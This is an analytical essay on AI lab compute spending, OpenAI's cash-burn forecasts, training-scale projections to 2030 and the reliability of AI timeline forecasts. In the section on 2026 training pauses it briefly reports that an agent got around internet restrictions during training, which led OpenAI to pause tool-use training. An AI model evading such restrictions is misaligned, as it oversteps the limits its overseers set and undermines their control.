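OpenAI told investors in February that it would spend about $600 billion on compute, and by July its presentation had $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). A figure of $750 billion also circulated that month (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). An analyst at Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and got $614 billion by 2030 if every project runs on time (IT之家, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). These contracts cover about 70% of the July plan. OpenAI mostly pays as capacity opens, so construction delays would push some of the cost beyond 2030.

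OpenAI also has to raise the money. Under the July plan, revenue would rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and the company would burn $278 billion of cash over that period, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). The $122 billion it raised in March would run out by 2028. OpenAI is now seeking $20 billion, after earlier aiming for $30 billion or more at a higher valuation, according to *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари* on the Macedonian site Denar.mk. Covering the rest of the cash burn would take about eight $20 billion rounds.

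OpenAI's earlier forecasts of its own cash flow give little reason to trust the new one. The first three rows below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026), and the last comes from CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

| Forecast made | Cash flow in 2026, $ billion | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| early 2025 | −8 | −20 | −11 | +41 |
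| autumn 2025 | −17 | −35 | −47 | +38 |
| early 2026 | −25 | −57 | −85 | +39 |
| December 2026 | −45 | −40 | – | – |

OpenAI kept raising its projected losses for the middle years, and the 2026 figure grew more than fivefold in under two years, but its first three forecasts for 2030 show roughly the same surplus. This makes the 2030 number look more like a target than an estimate. The latest change is milder than it seems, because the combined loss for 2026 and 2027 rose only from $82 billion to $85 billion. OpenAI also now expects $105 billion of revenue in 2027, up from about $62 billion in the early 2026 forecast. The $856 billion plan is serious but much less secure than the big cloud companies' 2027 budgets.

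### Can training keep scaling to 2030?

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded that training could keep scaling until the end of the decade, with runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP, or 200 times Grok 4's training compute. If Grok 4 is still the record, the largest run must grow 3.8-fold a year for four years to reach that size, which is slightly slower than the historical rate. The stall since mid-2025 therefore hasn't ruled the forecast out.

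The sources of growth would have to change, though. In the Epoch AI figures that Heffernan relays, training compute grew each year through 1.7 times as many chips, runs 1.5 times as long and chips 1.4 times as fast. If runs kept lengthening at that rate for four more years, a run like GPT-4.5's would go from 90–165 days to 15–27 months, and developers are unlikely to wait that long for a model. If runs stop getting longer, developers will have to multiply the number of chips by about 2.7 a year.

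A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP lasting 90 to 165 days would need 13–23 million H100-equivalents at Grok 4's rate of 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour. The world had about that many in May 2026. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.25-fold a year, the run will need only 2–3% of it by the end of 2030. If the stock grows 1.5-fold a year, the run will need 10–18%, probably more than any one developer would spare. So Epoch AI's forecast depends heavily on the spending boom lasting and on developers choosing to put that much compute into one model over other uses.

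The training pauses of 2026 also matter more for this forecast than for capex. In August, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, it paused tool-use training for its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions during training, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

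The largest training run is growing four- to fivefold a year, so a month's delay makes it 11–13% smaller at any given date than it would have been, and a year's delay makes it 75–80% smaller. Companies still have to pay for their chips and buildings during a pause, and OpenAI's spending surged in the same half-year that it stopped training. In a long industry-wide pause, though, developers would have less reason to order more compute, because they use much of it for research. Fitzgerald thinks the four big companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market". Safety worries have also affected financing directly, leading Sam Altman to postpone OpenAI's stock-market listing beyond 2026.

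### Four dates for advanced AI

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it can direct enormous resources at that target. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced, based on its own measurements, that it had already built an automated research "intern", which does well-defined tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

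One way to adjust the date is to apply Benjamin Todd's rule of reading "six months" from a company leader as six to eighteen. Applied to the fifteen months left, the rule gives a range from March 2028 to about September 2030. Todd derived it from much shorter forecasts, so the upper end could easily be too early.

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario had several milestones for the end of 2026, which project members listed when they graded their first year, and it did well on two of them. One was that the leading company would have $55 billion of annualized revenue, and Anthropic's was already $68 billion in the third quarter. The other was that AI would speed up AI research by a factor of 1.9. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has doubled, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. That implies a factor of about 1.8, although the estimate has a wide range and measures something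 slightly different.

The scenario did badly on time horizons. The central version of the model behind it predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete coding tasks of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, with 80% success. The longest horizon METR had measured by May was 3.1 hours. Even if that doubled every 97 days, it would not reach 120 hours until about September 2027. Lifland's new date of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher therefore relies on revenue and research speed, and gives less weight to time horizons, where his group's forecast was furthest off. He may be right, since nobody knows how long a horizon such a researcher would need. But his median was in the 2030s at the start of the year, so it has moved five years within a year and could move back.

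The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected models to reach an 8-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, but even at METR's old, slower doubling time of about seven months, models would get there early in 2027. METR may not be able to confirm it, because a model with an 8-hour horizon at 80% success would probably have a 50% horizon far beyond the 16 hours METR's tasks can measure. The experts could still be right about 2050, since their definition of AGI is demanding and people's short-run accuracy has been only weakly related to their long-run views.

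The dates that surveys give also vary for reasons unrelated to AI. Sarma and colleagues report that framing a question differently can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. Some Metaculus questions about human-level AI also require skill with robots, and a forecaster can't learn much about robots from the compute that goes into language models.

### How far a date moves when the requirement is wrong

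John Crox's rerun of Tom Davidson's model forecasts AI that can do every task in about 2030. It is the easiest forecast to stress-test because it starts from compute. Effective compute has recently grown 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, so a mid-2030 date implies that the model requires another 3.6 orders of magnitude from the end of 2026. The table divides this gap by the yearly gain, as before, to show how the date changes if the requirement is one or two orders of magnitude higher or lower. The last two columns assume slower growth in training compute, with algorithms still improving threefold a year.

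| Compute requirement | Recent pace (10.7× a year) | Training compute grows 1.9× a year | Training compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times lower | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 10 times lower | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 |
| as Crox assumed | 2030 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 10 times higher | 2031 | 2033 | 2036 |
| 100 times higher | 2032 | 2034 | 2038 |

At the recent pace, an uncertainty of one order of magnitude either way in the compute requirement gives a two-year range for the forecast date, and two orders give a four-year range. If training compute stops growing, these ranges double to four and eight years. An error of two orders of magnitude would not be unusual, because Crox cut Davidson's requirement by 3.7 orders.

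A slowdown in compute also delays distant targets more than near ones, adding two years to the date in the top row and six to the date in the bottom row. A forecaster who is unsure about both the requirement and the money gets a central date of 2030 with a range skewed late, from 2028 to 2038.

The simple version ignores AI's own contribution to research, which would have the opposite effect. If effective compute gained orders of magnitude twice as fast, the central date would be late 2028, and an error of two orders of magnitude either way in the requirement would move it to late 2027 or late 2029. The date depends more on whether METR's estimate for Anthropic means that this speedup has begun, and whether it would last, than on most of the disagreements about the requirement.

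### Discount the dates, or widen them?

Many readers conclude from this record that capability forecasts deserve very little weight, and they have good reasons. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no body of resolved forecasts to calibrate its methods against, and that people in the same organisation often draw very different conclusions about timelines from the same data.

Scott Alexander accepts most of that but objects to what some critics conclude from it. In his Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's report, he describes critics who notice that a model could be wrong and then go on believing that nothing unusual will happen soon, which he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. An unreliable forecast can be too late as well as too early, and he thinks Cotra's was about twenty years too late. He gives the forecasts that followed hers only a little weight, enough to turn near-total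 uncertainty into partial uncertainty. He disagrees with the sceptics about what to believe after discounting the forecasts. "Probably not for decades" is also a forecast, usually one with less work behind it.

His main example is weaker than he suggests because nobody can check Cotra's date yet. The test scores, which panels repeatedly underestimated, support his view better. The executives' missed dates and the first year of *AI 2027*'s forecasts are evidence against it.

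How readers should adjust a forecast depends on its date. An event forecast for 2027 could happen only a few months earlier but decades later, so readers should allow mostly for a later date. An event forecast for 2050 could happen up to 23 years earlier, and the panel that made that forecast has already seen faster progress than it expected, so readers should also allow for an earlier date.

Sarma and colleagues suggest using the forecasts as scenarios and agreeing in advance on what would change the plan. Their examples are AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or that substantially automate more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise any plan that assumes advanced AI is far off. Some decisions, such as help for workers who lose their jobs, can wait for evidence. A utility that needs a turbine by 2032 has to order it now, but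 it can base the order mainly on forecasts of construction and power demand, without predicting when AI will match a human researcher.
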